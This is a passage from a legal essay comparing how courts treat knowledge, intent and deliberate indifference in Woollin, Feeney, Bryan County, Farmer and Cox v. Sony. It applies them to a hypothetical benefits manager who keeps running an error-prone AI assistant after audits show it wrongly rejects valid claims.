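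The Court observed that policymakers who keep to an approach they know has failed to prevent wrongdoing by employees may show deliberate indifference. That remark did not decide the case, which was about a single hiring decision, not a failed programme. The Court said only that persistence "may" establish a conscious disregard of the consequences, which leaves room for other explanations, such as the lack of a better approach. Even policymakers who consciously disregard a consequence may not want it to happen.

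A local government is easier to hold liable for deliberate indifference than an official is. In *Farmer*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that under an earlier case, *Canton v. Harris*, a city can be deliberately indifferent if its need for better training was obvious, even if no one noticed it. The Court said it treated officials differently partly because a government's subjective state of mind is hard to determine.

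### An internet provider and its repeat infringers

The most recent of these cases involved far more notices than the others. Cox Communications has about six million internet subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired a firm to trace illegal file-sharing, and in roughly two years it sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying accounts used for it. Cox sent warnings, suspended accounts and, after thirteen notices, considered cutting a subscriber off. In that period it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The music companies also quoted employees who seemed more interested in keeping the revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion.

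On 25 March 2026, all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service for that purpose. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Neither was true of Cox. Knowing that some customers would infringe and doing too little about it was not enough to make Cox liable. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seemingly rejected an older standard, under which a provider could be liable if it knew about infringement and materially contributed to it.

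Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that the evidence did not show an intent to help infringers, but objected to allowing only two kinds of proof. In her example, a customer tells a provider that a rival cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the provider can still sell him a connection without fear of liability. She also thought the ruling made pointless a 1998 statute that protects providers from such lawsuits if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers.

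She would have applied the general law on aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. She quoted the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an earlier edition of the summary that Crump discusses. The law treats someone who goes ahead knowing that a result is substantially certain "as if he had in fact desired" it, and the words "as if" fit the accountability reading.

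Sotomayor has the better argument about evidence. If intent is a fact about the provider, it is hard to see why only two kinds of conduct could be evidence of it. The majority's rule makes more sense as a limit on liability for what other people do. One internet address may serve a household, a coffee shop or a college dormitory, so a provider that had to cut off every suspect address would also cut off many people who had copied nothing.

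### The answers compared

| Case | What notice adds | What is still missing for intent | What liability follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Woollin* | It can show that the defendant foresaw the result | Foresight of a virtual certainty, and a jury willing to find intention from it | Murder if the jury finds it; manslaughter in Woollin's own case |
| *Feeney* | Foresight and, if the effect was inevitable, some evidence of purpose | Acting at least partly because of the effect | None for unconstitutional discrimination |
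| *Bryan County* | It can show that the present approach has failed | An aim, though liability doesn't require one | Possible damages for deliberate indifference |
| *Farmer* | It helps to prove that the official knew of the risk | Purpose, or knowledge that harm will follow, though liability requires neither | Damages or a court order, unless the official responded reasonably |
| *Cox* | Knowledge that some customers infringe | Encouragement, or a service with no substantial lawful use | None for the customers' infringement |

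### Reasons for a middle grade, and an objection

Deliberate indifference allows a court to condemn someone for letting a known danger continue without deciding whether he wanted the harm. In the cases leading up to *Woollin*, judges stretched intention to cover such people instead. As a result, trial judges gave juries inconsistent tests, and higher courts kept overturning the results. Indifference is also easier to prove than motive, because a file of warnings and replies may show what an official knew and what he did about it, but rarely shows his reasons.

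One objection is that people who want the harm will plead indifference. An official who dislikes benefit claimants could leave a faulty assistant running and say he was busy. Where indifference is enough for liability, this plea doesn't help him much, because he has admitted what the claimant needed to prove. He avoids only a finding of intent and perhaps a heavier penalty. That finding can still matter, because a court that treats his malice as neglect may order a new assistant and leave him in charge of it. He may then find another way to turn claimants down.

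The objection is stronger where the law has no middle grade of fault, such as deliberate indifference. A legislature that pleads indifference wins outright under *Feeney*, and so does an internet provider under *Cox*. This is a reason to recognise deliberate indifference in more areas of law, but judges would then have to review a great many policies with known side effects, since many laws, as the U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Feeney*, affect some groups more than others.

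Others think the middle grade requires victims to prove too much. *The Role of Fault in § 1983 Municipal Liability* concerns the statute people use to sue local governments for violating their constitutional rights. It proposes holding those governments liable for ordinary carelessness in hiring and supervision. A court would ask whether policymakers should have known of the risk and whether they acted reasonably, and victims would not have to prove conscious disregard. This standard is attractive for compensation, since a wrongly refused claimant needs her rent whether or not a manager had read the audit. It would also give managers a reason to look for problems. But a finding of carelessness doesn't show whether a manager knew of the problem and carried on, so a panel that wants to allocate blame still needs to ask what each manager knew.

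### The official who leaves the assistant running

None of these rulings directly governs the benefits office, but their reasoning can be applied to it. Suppose a manager reads the second audit, accepts its figures and leaves the assistant running. At that audit's error rate, the assistant is practically certain to wrongly reject at least one claim in even a hundred valid ones, so a panel applying the *Woollin* test could find that he obliquely intended the rejections. Not knowing whose claims will fail would not excuse him under *Farmer*, because exposing people to a known risk is enough.

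He does not meet the test in *Feeney* if he only fears a backlog, because he keeps the assistant in spite of the rejections. The finance officer who wanted the savings would meet the "because of" part of the test, but a claim of unconstitutional discrimination would also require that she meant to disadvantage an identifiable group, such as women.

*Cox* does little to help the manager, because Cox's subscribers chose for themselves to copy music, whereas the assistant decides claims for the manager's own office. The assistant's supplier is more like Cox, since it sells a product with many lawful uses to a customer who decides how to use it. But the ruling concerns copyright, and the supplier may have designed the part that fails.

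Deliberate indifference is the standard that best fits the manager's case, if losing a benefit is serious enough to count. Whether he is guilty of it depends on his response. Removing "missing documents" as a ground for rejection would probably count in his favour, as under French's principle, but sending out the same written instruction again would be continuing an approach he knows has failed, as in the remark from *Bryan County*. If he had left the audit unopened because he strongly suspected what it contained, he would be like the official who refuses to hear about the needle.

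A manager who honestly believes that the auditors have misclassified the claims is not deliberately indifferent under *Farmer*, even if his belief is unsound, but he might well be liable under a negligence standard. A panel could test his sincerity by asking whether he had a few of the disputed files checked. It should also ask a manager who feared a backlog why clerks could not review the assistant's rejections while the office looked for a repair. After the third audit, that manager would need a very good answer, because he would know that two corrections had failed and that about one valid claim in twenty was still being refused.
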